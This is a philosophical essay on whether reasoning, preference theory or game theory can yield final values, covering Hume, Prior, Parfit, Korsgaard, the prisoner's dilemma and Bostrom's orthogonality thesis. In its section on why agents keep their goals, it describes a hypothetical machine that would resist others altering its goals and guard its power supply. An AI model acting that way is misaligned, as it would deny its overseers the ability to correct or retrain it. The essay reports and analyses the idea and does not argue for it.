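# Whether rationality, preference or game theory can supply values, and whether intelligence constrains goals

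## What would it mean to derive values?

Moral philosophers have long asked whether anyone can work out what to want by reasoning alone, and the question has taken newer forms in decision theory and game theory. The reasoning might start from plain facts about the world, from the agent's existing preferences, or from its dealings with others who want different things. To derive a value, the agent would have to end up with a new aim because the reasoning showed that it should have that aim. Most of the interest is in moral values, which are also the hardest to derive.

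The question matters in practice to people who build artificial intelligence. If good reasoning led every capable mind to the same decent goals, a machine much more intelligent than its makers would adopt those goals without their help. If reasoning does not do this, the makers have to build the goals in.

### Goals, preferences and intelligence

A final goal, or end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. If a woman is saving money to visit her sister, the money is an instrumental goal, and she loses her reason to save if her sister moves in next door. The visit may be instrumental too, for example if she wants to borrow her sister's car, but the chain eventually ends in a final goal. Nobody disputes that reasoning produces new instrumental goals, but people disagree about whether it can also produce final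 ones.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The machine might guard its power supply because it needs power to count, yet place no value on survival for its own sake. Similarly, filing a tax return serves the ends of people with very different goals, but, as Bostrom remarks, one would not normally say they have a drive to do it.

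A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's choices maximise expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by each outcome's probability. Suppose a walker prefers the coast to the hills and the hills to staying at home, and the numbers are 10, 6 and 0. She can have the hills for certain, or toss a coin between the coast and home. The toss has an expected value of 5, half of 10 plus half of 0, so she takes the hills. If she preferred the toss, the hills would need a number below 5, because the numbers record what she would choose. They give her no reason to like the coast, and the arithmetic works equally well for someone who assigns 10 to staying at home.

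People use "intelligence" to mean many things. Bostrom deliberately uses it narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to given ends. Some philosophers use "rationality" for something richer. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future normally, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, so he prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner. If "intelligence" included having sensible ends, intelligent agents would have sensible ends by definition, and we would learn nothing about how a powerful planner will behave.

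### Hume's two claims

In Book III, Part I of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume made two claims that later readers often conflate. One is about which conclusions follow from which premises, and the other is about what motivates people.

Hume makes the claim about inference in a single paragraph. He complains that writers on morality begin by establishing that there is a God or making observations about human affairs, in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". Because this "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he thinks they should explain how anyone could deduce it from sentences that contain no such relation. Philosophers now use the term "is-ought gap" for the claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Charles Pigden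 (1989) gives the example that "I ought to do X" does not follow from "God commands that I do X". The argument needs a further premise, that if God commands something then I ought to do it, and that premise is a moral one. Arguments from human happiness or the course of evolution also need a moral premise.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant to make such a general claim. Kariel Giarolo (2013), in *É possível derivar dever ser de ser?* ("Is it possible to derive ought from is?"), reports Alasdair MacIntyre's view that Hume derives an "ought" from an "is" in his own account of justice. The general claim is worth testing whether or not Hume held it.

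Hume bases his claim about motivation on a definition of reason as the discovery of truth and falsehood. A desire or an action is neither true nor false, because it makes no statement that could be mistaken, so reason cannot contradict a desire. Reason can affect a person's conduct in only two ways, by revealing that something he already has a passion for exists, or by showing him how to get it. Hume's example is a man who sees a fruit from a distance, wrongly takes it for delicious, and then chooses the wrong way to reach it. Both are mistakes of fact, and according to Hume reasoning can correct no other kind. If the man learns that the fruit is disagreeable, he will stop wanting it, but only because he wanted a pleasant taste all along.

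Hume argues that the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason, because morality moves people to act and reason alone does not. He thought morality comes from feeling instead. The argument is valid, but one can reject its premise that moral judgments move people, which is closely related to what philosophers now call motivational internalism.

Either claim could be true without the other. A philosopher might think that the basic moral truths are self-evident and that anybody who properly sees them will want to act on them. She can accept the is-ought gap, because she never supposed that anyone deduced those truths from facts about the world, but she rejects Hume's view of motivation. Some philosophers who shared much of this outlook did accept the gap. Pigden observes that the rationalist Ralph Cudworth introduced the point into British philosophy before Hume, and that Thomas Reid,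 who thought moral judgments describe something, readily adopted it when he found it in Hume. Pigden calls Hume's paragraph on "ought" largely independent of what Hume says about the passions.

If someone proved from physics and psychology that one ought to relieve suffering, there would be no is-ought gap. Hume could still be right that reason alone does not motivate action. A machine might follow the proof, store the conclusion as another fact, and go back to an unrelated goal such as counting grains of sand. Hume saw this possibility himself, writing that knowing virtue is one thing and that it is another "to conform the will to it".

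### Prior's puzzle

The logician Arthur Prior defended the is-ought gap in a book of 1949 and attacked it in an article of 1960. His best-known example comes to this:

> The English drink a lot of tea.
> Therefore, either the English drink a lot of tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This is valid, since any statement A entails "A or B", whatever B may be. Magnus and Mandle (2014), in *What kind of is-ought gap is there*, set out why it is hard to brush aside. If the conclusion is a moral statement, then a moral statement follows from a fact about tea. A defender of the gap will want to say that the conclusion is not really moral, since it permits and forbids nothing. But then it counts as a factual statement, and anyone may use it as a factual premise:

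> Either the English drink a lot of tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
> The English do not drink a lot of tea.
> Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

The defender has now classified both premises as factual, and the conclusion seems clearly moral. So a valid argument seems to lead from facts to an "ought" whichever way one classifies the "either/or" sentence.

The usual reply is that the original argument's validity doesn't depend on its moral words. The argument remains valid if "ought to be shot" is replaced with "ought to be given a pension". Magnus and Mandle call moral content vacuous when it can be exchanged like this for any other content. Pigden gives a parallel example: the fact that tea-drinking is common in England also entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs, but this is of no interest to zoology. The defensible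 version of the gap is therefore that no moral conclusion follows from factual premises unless its moral content is vacuous.

The follow-up argument, which concludes that New Zealanders ought to be shot, is not vacuous, but the word "ought" already appears in its premises. Combining the two arguments doesn't help, because the only ground given for the "either/or" sentence was that the English drink a lot of tea, and the follow-up argument denies this. Someone who learned that the English had given up tea, and who still believed the "either/or" sentence, would need another reason for believing it, and that would have to be a reason to think New Zealanders ought to be shot.

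Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, says he can prove the repaired thesis, provided that "ought" is not a logical word like "and" or "not". For logics that have special rules for "ought", he relies on a longer proof by Gerhard Schurz. It implies that if facts plus logic yielded a sentence containing a duty to smite the godless, they would equally yield a parallel sentence containing a duty to smite the godly, so logic alone never supports one course of action over its opposite.

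This result is solid but narrower than people tend to think. It holds for hedgehogs as much as for duties, so it isn't specific to morality. It also doesn't rule out arguments that depend on the meanings of words. "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" is not valid by its form, but anyone who understands "bachelor" would accept it. John Searle argued in 1964 that promising works in the same way. If Jones says "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars", it follows from what a promise is that, other things being equal, Jones ought to pay. Pigden replies that it follows only that Jones ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*, much as a chess player in check ought to deal with the check according to the rules of chess. That seems right, at least for an agent that has no values yet. Such an agent could know the rules of promising in full and regard them as most people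 regard the rules of a game they don't play.

Magnus and Mandle instead compare practical reasoning to scientific inference. Scientists melt one sample of bismuth and infer the melting point of bismuth in general, although no rule of deduction permits it. Magnus and Mandle suggest that we could likewise infer directly from the lovely weather that we ought to go on a picnic. We could either add the premise that nice weather is a reason for picnics or adopt a rule of inference that makes the premise unnecessary, and they consider the choice between these a practical one. This is a reasonable account of how people argue when they already share a great deal. But they say themselves that the choice is a question of values, so an agent that started with no values would have no basis for choosing.

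### Fischer's queen

Max Black's example, also from 1964, looks much more like everyday reasoning. It concerns two chess champions, Bobby Fischer and Mikhail Botvinnik, and Giarolo quotes it in full. In substance:

> Fischer wants to mate Botvinnik.
> The one and only way to do it is for Fischer to move the queen.
> Therefore, Fischer should move the queen.

Black insisted that both premises are statements of fact. By "wants" he meant that Fischer has set about finding the steps that lead to mate, which one can observe, rather than that Fischer has a vague longing. Yet the conclusion is about what Fischer should do.

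One objection is that the example does not address Hume's thesis. *On Hume's Is-Ought Thesis* points out that the thesis, as generally understood, concerns ethical conclusions, whereas Black took it to cover every conclusion that is not a statement of fact. Advice about a chess queen is not an ethical conclusion. The objection is correct, but the example still matters, because if facts can yield a "should" in chess, it is natural to try the same with morality.

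The problem is that the "should" depends on what Fischer wants. If he had taken a bribe and wanted to lose, then in the same position he should leave the queen alone, and this "should" would be just as justified as the first. The premise is only that Fischer has a certain desire. Nothing in the argument bears on whether he ought to have it, or whether it would be better for him to want something else. The same reasoning implies that a poisoner who wants his victim dead, and has only one poison strong enough, should use it.

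Philosophers sometimes express this by saying that Black's conclusion is implicitly conditional, meaning that *if* Fischer wants to mate Botvinnik, he should move the queen. Black's defenders can reasonably reply that Fischer does want to mate Botvinnik, so he should simply move the queen. Granting this concedes very little, because the "should" still no longer applies once Fischer stops wanting to win. Black came close to conceding this. According to Giarolo, he allowed that a gap remains between the factual premises and the practical conclusion, and that only the agent's willingness to engage in the relevant activity can bridge it.

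Black also offered an argument that doesn't mention desire: doing A will produce pain; apart from that pain, doing A will have the same consequences as not doing it; therefore A ought not to be done. Almost everyone agrees at once because they already believe that pointless pain is bad, so the argument looks complete without stating that belief. An agent who lacked it could accept both premises and reject the conclusion without contradicting itself. Giarolo also holds that Black's arguments fail to disprove the is-ought gap.

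The chess example does clearly show how reasoning produces instrumental goals. Fischer starts with an end and a position on the board, and by reasoning he arrives at a new aim, moving the queen. This is the second of the two jobs Hume left to reason, and "intelligence" in the thin sense means doing it well.

### A game with numbers

Botvinnik is trying to stop him. When an agent's results depend on what others choose, so do the best means to its ends. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoffs are utilities in the sense above. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by being the only one to change strategy.

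The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Each player either cooperates with the other or defects, and neither can see what the other does before choosing. With one common set of payoffs, the game looks like this:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 3, the other gets 3 | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
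| **You defect** | You get 5, the other gets 0 | You get 1, the other gets 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives you more in both cases, and the other player faces the same payoffs. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, while mutual cooperation is not, since switching alone raises a player's payoff from 3 to 5.

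Any selfishness in this result comes from the payoffs, so the result does not prove that rational agents are selfish. Suppose the table shows sums of money, and each player cares about the other's money exactly as much as their own. Each player's utility is then the total in the box. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5; if the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 2. Both players therefore cooperate, and there is no dilemma. The reasoning is the same in both versions, and only the players' values have changed.

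### Three separate questions

Asking whether an agent could derive its values may raise any of three questions. The first is whether a statement about what ought to be follows validly from facts, preferences or strategic considerations. This is a question about arguments, and its answer doesn't depend on whether any agents exist. The second is a question about motivation, namely whether an agent that made such an inference would care enough about the conclusion to act on it. The third is whether it is possible to build highly capable agents that don't care about such conclusions. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis addresses the third question by claiming that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

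Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone could believe there is a sound proof of a moral code, and that every human who understood the proof would live by the code, and still expect that a competent engineer could build a brilliant planner that never understood the proof.

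## Can reasoning from preferences produce new ends?

An agent that already has preferences can reason from them. It might find that they conflict and that it has to change one, or that it would do better by its own standards if it wanted something new. Either way, it would end up with an aim it didn't have before, and the question is how much of that aim comes from the reasoning and how much from its earlier preferences.

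### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem that underlies most talk of utility functions. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. An outcome that is certain counts as a lottery too. The theorem has four axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries L and M, the agent prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent between them.
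2. Transitivity: if the agent likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between having M for certain and a gamble that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
4. Independence: the agent prefers L to M exactly when it prefers "L with probability p, otherwise N" to "M with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above zero.

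If an agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions, some utility function represents them. For the walker who likes the coast best, then the hills, then staying at home, we can set the utility of the coast at 10 and of home at 0. We then offer her a choice between the hills for certain and a gamble between the coast and home, and raise the chance of the coast until she is indifferent. If that happens at 60 per cent, the hills get 6, because 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

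The 10 and the 0 were arbitrary. Multiplying every number by 3 and adding 20 gives 50, 38 and 20, which predict the same choices: the gamble at 60 per cent is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38, the same as the hills. Her preferences therefore determine the function except for its scale and zero point, much as one can measure the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. So the theorem gives no meaning to the claim that the walker's 10 is more than somebody else's 8.

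The converse of the theorem also holds. Whatever numbers we assign to the outcomes, an agent that maximises their expected value will satisfy all four axioms. Expected values are ordinary numbers, so the agent can compare any two of them and its preferences never form a cycle. Continuity and independence follow from the way averages work. If we reverse the sign of every number, we get an agent that wants exactly the opposite and is just as consistent. A person devoted to relieving suffering and a person devoted to causing it can both satisfy the axioms, so nobody could use the axioms alone to argue one of them into the other's position.

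### The money pump

The axioms might still force some changes on an agent that violates them. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that takes money from an agent with circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay $1 for each swap to the option it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, and finally A for B plus $1. The agent accepts all three trades and ends up with A again, $3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so the trader can repeat the process.

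An agent that foresees this loss has a reason to change its preferences, but only because it already wanted to keep its money. The argument also doesn't settle which preference to change. If the agent reverses its preference for C over A, A becomes its favourite. Reversing A over B makes B the favourite, and reversing B over C makes C the favourite. The agent needs some other ground for choosing among these changes.

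An agent with circular preferences may not even need to repair them. Bostrom discusses the parallel case of an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent, so that a bookmaker could offer it a set of bets on which it is bound to lose. He points out that if the agent doesn't expect to meet such bookmakers, or has a policy of never betting, it loses little by staying inconsistent and saves the effort of sorting out its beliefs. The same seems true of circular preferences, which lose an agent money only if it keeps accepting trades from someone who exploits them.

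The philosopher and economist John Broome argued that transitivity rules nothing out until someone settles which options count as the same. His example is Maurice, whose preferences seem circular. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But when the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

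Maurice can deny this by saying that staying at home is merely restful when the alternative was Rome but cowardly when the alternative was a mountain, so these are two different options and he ranks them differently. This is sensible, but anyone can say something similar. The agent in the money pump could insist that "A when I might have had B" and "A when I might have had C" are different things, and then no set of choices between pairs would ever count against it. The trader still gains 3, but the agent can claim to have bought something with the money.

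To use the axiom, then, we need a rule about which differences between options matter. Broome proposed treating two options as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice passes this test, but the mere fact that B was also available presumably doesn't. Such a rule goes well beyond consistency, because it implies that caring about some things is irrational. A follower of Hume who wanted to criticise people only for inconsistency would need a richer view of reason to justify it.

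### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is a good test of whether a consistent preference can be irrational, because he makes no factual mistake. He knows that the pain will be just as bad, that he will feel it, and that Tuesday is only a name in the calendar.

In Parfit's original version, the man cares about pain in the usual way once Tuesday arrives, and this costs him money. On Monday he would pay to move a painful operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay to put it off until Wednesday, and on Wednesday until the following Tuesday. He pays twice a week and never has the operation. Still, his preferences on any given day are consistent, and a utility function can represent them by adding up the pain on all days except future Tuesdays and making the total negative. On Monday, agony the next day scores 0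 and a pinprick on Wednesday scores slightly less, so he chooses the agony.

Parfit objected that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. A more general argument is that *when* a pain happens makes no difference to how much it hurts. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, calls this an excellent argument against people who put off a pain even though it will be worse later, but warns that it is a "two-edged sword". If a purely selfish person uses it against someone who cares less about the distant future, the second person can reply that *who* feels a pain makes no difference to how much it hurts either. And if differences that leave the pain unchanged can't matter, it is irrational to care more about one's own pain than a stranger's.

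That would take us from ordinary prudence to something close to impartial morality. But the principle is too strong for most people to accept, even when only their own pain is involved. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either he had ten hours of agony in an operation yesterday, or he will have one hour of agony in an operation later today. He would much rather learn that he had the ten hours yesterday, and most people would agree, although this means more pain in his life as a whole. If that preference is reasonable, the timing of a pain can matter.

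So the objection to the Tuesday man has to be that this particular difference in timing is arbitrary, though others may matter. Parfit made the same complaint about an imaginary man who cares a great deal about people within a mile of him and hardly at all about people a little further away. I find it hard to disagree about either man, but the complaint depends on a judgment about which differences are worth caring about. Maurice's critics needed the same kind of judgment, and critics can't derive it from the axioms in his case or the Tuesday man's.

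Parfit considered the proposal to avoid that judgment by asking what the man would want if he knew all the facts and thought clearly, and saw a dilemma in it. If "thinking clearly" excludes strange preferences by definition, whoever wrote the definition has already decided which preferences are irrational. If it doesn't, whether clear thinking removes them is a matter of fact, and some people may still have them when they think clearly.

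Sharon Street, a philosopher who holds that an agent's reasons depend on what it already values, defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper. Richard Chappell summarises and answers her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street argues that if the man's preferences changed at midnight, he would be more like two people at war, one of whom schedules agony for the other. She asks us instead to imagine Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. She argues that Indy seems less irrational when we picture his life in detail. During a painful Tuesday he is calm, perhaps like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and he doesn't suffer as other people would.

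Chappell replies that this changes the example. If Indy suffers less on Tuesdays, he has an ordinary preference for pain that won't make him suffer. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we have to keep the experience the same. So Chappell offers Indy a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, when a machine will make him believe it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

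This seems a good reply to the claim that Indy is easy to sympathise with. It works less well against Street's wider view, because an agent that chose the Tuesday would still be consistent. Chappell judges such an agent irrational, but he says this judgment rests on intuition, and an agent without that intuition would have no reason of its own to change its mind.

### Making a vague end specific

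Several philosophers think Hume missed a third use of reason, besides discovering facts and finding means, which is working out what an end consists of. For example, a retired teacher who wants to be useful to her town can't look for the best means yet, because she hasn't decided what being useful would consist of. She could stand for the council, but she hates meetings. She could drive people to hospital, but she wants to keep her mornings free. She decides to teach adults to read two evenings a week. For her, teaching them is what being useful consists of, rather than a means to being useful later, and she may well come to value it for itself.

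In *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), a dissertation that draws on Aristotle and Kant, Henry Richardson argues that people can rationally establish, specify and reconcile their ends, including final ends. Richardson (1994) set out the theory at book length and suggested how groups might reason about ends together. Aurel Kolnai had gone further in 1962. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists him among the philosophers who hold that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, and that finding the means is just reasoning about facts.

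The teacher's case suggests that Hume's list was too short. She reasoned her way to an aim she could not have named a month earlier, and she did so without discovering any fact about cause and effect. But her reasoning worked by fitting a vague end to the other things she cared about, so someone with the same vague end who loved meetings would have stood for the council. This kind of reasoning also needs a vague end to start from. Somebody who wants justice could reason for years about what it involves and change their life as a result, but an agent that wants to count grains of sand has little to specify beyond what counts as a grain.

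### Ends that consist in having ends

In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) tries to show that reasoning about means and ends can justify a *final* end. He gives the example of Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants a career. She considers what is open to her, settles on surgery and goes to medical school. Years later she pursues surgery for its own sake.

Schmidtz calls Kate's teenage goal of settling on a career a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by acquiring other ends. Finding someone to love is another example, since a person achieves it by coming to care about someone's happiness for its own sake.

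Schmidtz argues that Kate can pursue surgery as a final end even if she chose it in order to have a career, because her reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. This is his answer to the objection that surgery would then be only a means. He may have nurtured his own love of writing because it would help him get a university job, and still expect to want to write after he retires. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to carry on once she stopped caring about prestige. The goal of settling on a career also disappears, but only because she has achieved it, and her commitment to surgery remains.

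This answer is convincing, so an agent can have good instrumental grounds for acquiring a new final end. But Kate began by wanting a career. Schmidtz traces that desire to a more general desire to have something to live for, and then tries to justify the general desire too. People want to survive, and those who have something to live for are more likely to keep wanting to survive. Once they have such ends, survival becomes a means to pursuing them. Each end in the circle is now justified by another, so Schmidtz says there are no "loose ends".

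Schmidtz compares the original desire to survive to a launching pad, which the rocket leaves behind. The comparison fairly describes how a person's ends develop, but that development still needs a desire to start from. He concedes in a note that the argument doesn't get started for someone with no desire to live, unless they have another desire that can play a similar part, such as a desire for happiness or a dislike of boredom.

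The circle also does little to limit which ends a person adopts. Many careers, including some dishonest ones, would have given Kate something to live for. Schmidtz answers that we compare possible ends against ends we didn't choose, such as survival and being good at what we do, and that our culture supplies many of the options. By his account, an agent whose existing ends give it plenty to do has no need to look for more, so a person absorbed in counting sand would have no maieutic reason to take up anything else.

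### Why agents usually keep their goals

An agent also has a general reason not to change its final goals, because it has to evaluate any change using the goals it has now. Suppose the machine that counts sand could rewrite itself to count shells. If it did, it might count two billion shells instead of another billion grains of sand, but it doesn't yet care about shells. The machine will therefore leave its goal alone and try to stop others from altering it. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent revises its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant.

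Bostrom allows four kinds of exception. First, if others can see an agent's goals, it may change them as a social signal to get better treatment. Second, others may have preferences about what the agent wants, and it may change its goals to please or spite them. Third, an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, like a person who wants to become someone motivated by compassion. Fourth, an agent may delete part of a goal if storing it takes more resources than it is worth. Suppose the machine's goal includes a long clause about what to do if the island sinks. Storing the clause slows the count by ten grains a year, and each year the clause has a one in a million chance of saving a thousand grains. That is an average saving of a thousandth of a grain a year, so the machine should delete the clause.

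People seem much more relaxed about changing what they value. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have one, correctly predicting that they will come to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that they may already have wanted to become someone who cares about another person in that way, or wanted the experience of being a parent, which brings the change with it. Either explanation makes the decision resemble Kate's.

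In each of these cases, the agent changes a goal because its present goals favour the change, not because it sees that the goal is worthless and another is better.

### Becoming trustworthy for profit

The signalling exception can produce something that looks moral. Suppose a buyer whose only final goal is its own profit agrees to pay 6 for goods that are worth 10 to it and cost the seller 4. The seller has to deliver first.

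| | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| **No deal** | 0 | 0 |
| **Seller delivers, buyer pays** | 4 | 2 |
| **Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay** | 10 | −4 |

Once the goods arrive, the buyer gains 6 more by not paying. The seller can work this out, so it doesn't deliver, and the buyer gets nothing. Promising to pay doesn't help, since the buyer would have no reason to keep the promise. (Assume that there are no courts and that the two will never meet again.)

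Now suppose the buyer can rewrite its own goals and let the seller inspect the result. It adopts keeping its promises as a final goal, with enough weight that it would rather lose 6 than break this promise. The seller sees this and delivers, the buyer pays, and the buyer makes a profit of 4. By the standard of its *original* goal, the buyer was right to change, because 4 is better than 0.

The new goal has to be final. If the buyer valued promise-keeping only as a way of getting the goods, it would stop valuing it when the goods arrived, and the seller would know that. In Schmidtz's terms, the buyer chose the goal for profit but now pursues it for its own sake. It will keep its promises even when doing so leaves it worse off, and the argument about protecting goals implies that it will resist changing back.

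So instrumental reasoning can lead a selfish agent to an unselfish goal, but the conditions are demanding. The seller must be able to verify the change, because the buyer would get 10 by faking it and only 4 by really changing. The buyer must also lack a cheaper solution, such as leaving a deposit of 7 with a third party, which it would forfeit by not paying. Even then, the buyer's original goal gives it reason to make only the narrowest change the seller will accept, perhaps a commitment to keep promises to this seller about this delivery. A different partner might want a different goal altogether. For example, a gang that could inspect its recruits' motives would reward loyalty to the gang.

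The buyer ends up with the goals its partners will reward, which are moral only if the partners and the circumstances are right. David Gauthier tries to derive a general morality from similar reasoning in his theory of constrained maximisation, which concerns agents disposed to keep agreements with others like themselves.

### Korsgaard and Dreier on the means to an end

All of this reasoning assumes that an agent should take the means to its ends. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, thinks this assumption already commits us to more than Hume allowed. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (Korsgaard 2008, first published in 1997), she observes that most philosophers accept the requirement without asking what makes it binding.

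Suppose a man says he wants to learn the violin, owns one, and never practises. We want to say that he is failing to do what his own end requires. But if his ends are simply whatever he is most strongly moved to do, he never had this end. On that view nobody could ever fail to take the means to their ends, so the principle that we should take those means couldn't guide anyone. Donald Hubin opens *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) with a king from *The Little Prince* whose commands have the same problem. The king wants above all to be obeyed, so he commands the prince to yawn when the prince can't help yawning.

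To criticise the violinist, then, we need to distinguish what he happens to want from what he has committed himself to. Korsgaard thinks the commitment comes from his autonomy, meaning his capacity to give himself laws. As Wallace (2001) explains her view, choosing to do something means accepting a principle about which features of one's situation are reasons to do it. She argues that this commitment can bind him only if there is some reason to have the end. Otherwise he could drop the violin whenever practice became tedious, without violating anything. So unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends, we are not required to take the means to any end. If this is right, the popular view that reason requires only that we take the means to our ends is "incoherent", as the abstract of *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* puts it.

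James Dreier defended a Humean position in the same 1997 collection, but he concedes that the means-end rule can't depend on a desire. Suppose Fischer wants to checkmate Botvinnik and sees that moving the queen is the only way to do it, but seeing this has no influence on what he does. Giving him a further desire, to take the means to his ends, wouldn't help. Moving the queen would then be a means to satisfying that desire too, but facts of this kind don't influence him. Dreier takes the idea from Lewis Carroll's story about a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion, and still refuses after accepting a further premise that the conclusion follows.

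So one rule of reason, the means-end rule, applies to agents whatever they want. Dreier argues that someone who doesn't follow it can't have reasons for doing anything, because no fact about what would serve his ends can count as a reason for him. But someone who doesn't follow a moral rule can still have plenty of reasons, as successful criminals do. The argument therefore shows that the means-end rule is indispensable, but not that any moral rule is.

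Dreier's reply blocks the inference from one rule that doesn't depend on desire to many such rules, but it doesn't directly answer Korsgaard's claim that the means-end rule needs support from required ends. Another answer is that the rule, as many philosophers read it, bans the combination of having an end and refusing to take the necessary means. The violinist can comply by practising or by giving up the violin. Like transitivity, the rule on this reading requires something to change but doesn't specify what. This reading also avoids the unpleasant conclusion that a poisoner ought to use the poison, since he can comply equally well by deciding not to kill anyone. It answers Korsgaard because the violinist breaks the rule if he keeps his end and still doesn't practise, even if there is no end he is required to have.

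Korsgaard could say that this makes the rule too weak, because a person who abandons every end at the first difficulty would never break it and would hardly count as having ends at all. Such a person may well be bad at being an agent, but this shows at most that agents must stick to some of their ends for a while, and a dedicated poisoner does that. Some philosophers also doubt that the rule exists. Stephen Finlay argues in *Against All Reason* that a genuine norm of this kind must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they can violate, and that no version of the means-end rule, including Korsgaard's, passes both tests.

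Korsgaard's argument is nevertheless the only one of these that doesn't start from a particular prior end. Kate, the teacher and the promise-keeping buyer all start from something they want, and their new ends would have been different if they had wanted something else. Korsgaard's conclusion is supposed to hold for anyone who pursues anything. But by itself, her argument implies only that *some* ends are required. To show that they are moral ones, she needs her wider theory of what it is to be an agent.

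## Can game theory turn self-interest into morality?

The buyer and seller in the earlier example would never meet again. If they traded every week, the buyer would have a selfish reason to pay, because otherwise the seller would stop delivering. People often deal honestly for reasons like this. Some philosophers and economists have hoped to go further and show that an agent who cared only about its own ends would conclude, if it thought hard enough about other people, that it should be fair to them and keep its word.

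### Meeting again

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and neither knows which round will be the last. Both follow what game theorists call the grim strategy, cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round.

Later rounds count for less than the present one, either because the players are impatient or because the game might stop. Let d be the weight a player gives to the next round, so that a payoff two rounds away has weight d × d, and so on. A player who cooperates throughout gets 3 every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by 1 − d, cooperating is at least as good when

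3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which means d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At a weight of 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so cooperation breaks down. The threat to retaliate is believable because a player who expects the other to defect from now on can do no better than to defect too.

It matters that the players don't know which round will be the last. If both knew it was the tenth, they would defect in that round, since nobody could punish them afterwards. Nothing they did in the ninth round would then affect the tenth, so they would defect in the ninth too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

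The economist Ken Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, credits this idea to Hume, who wrote that he learns to do a man a service without feeling any real kindness, because he foresees that the man will return it. Binmore's modern example is the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones to examine without a written contract. A trader suspected of cheating permanently loses access to the market.

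None of these traders needs a new final goal to deal honestly. Honesty is a means to future business, so if someone entrusted a trader with diamonds worth more than a lifetime's trade, the same reasoning would favour stealing them.

### The folk theorem

In the early 1950s several game theorists independently worked out which outcomes players can sustain when a game is repeated. The result became known as the "folk theorem" because nobody could claim it. According to the theorem, if the players are patient enough and can observe one another's behaviour, any feasible pattern of average payoffs can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than a certain minimum. That minimum is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In this prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less.

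Mutual cooperation, at 3 each, is one of these equilibria. But Ann and Bob could instead repeat a cycle of eight rounds. In the first five, Ann cooperates while Bob defects, and in the last three both cooperate. Over the cycle Ann gets 9, an average of about 1.1 a round, and Bob gets 34, an average of about 4.2. If either departs from the pattern, both defect for ever.

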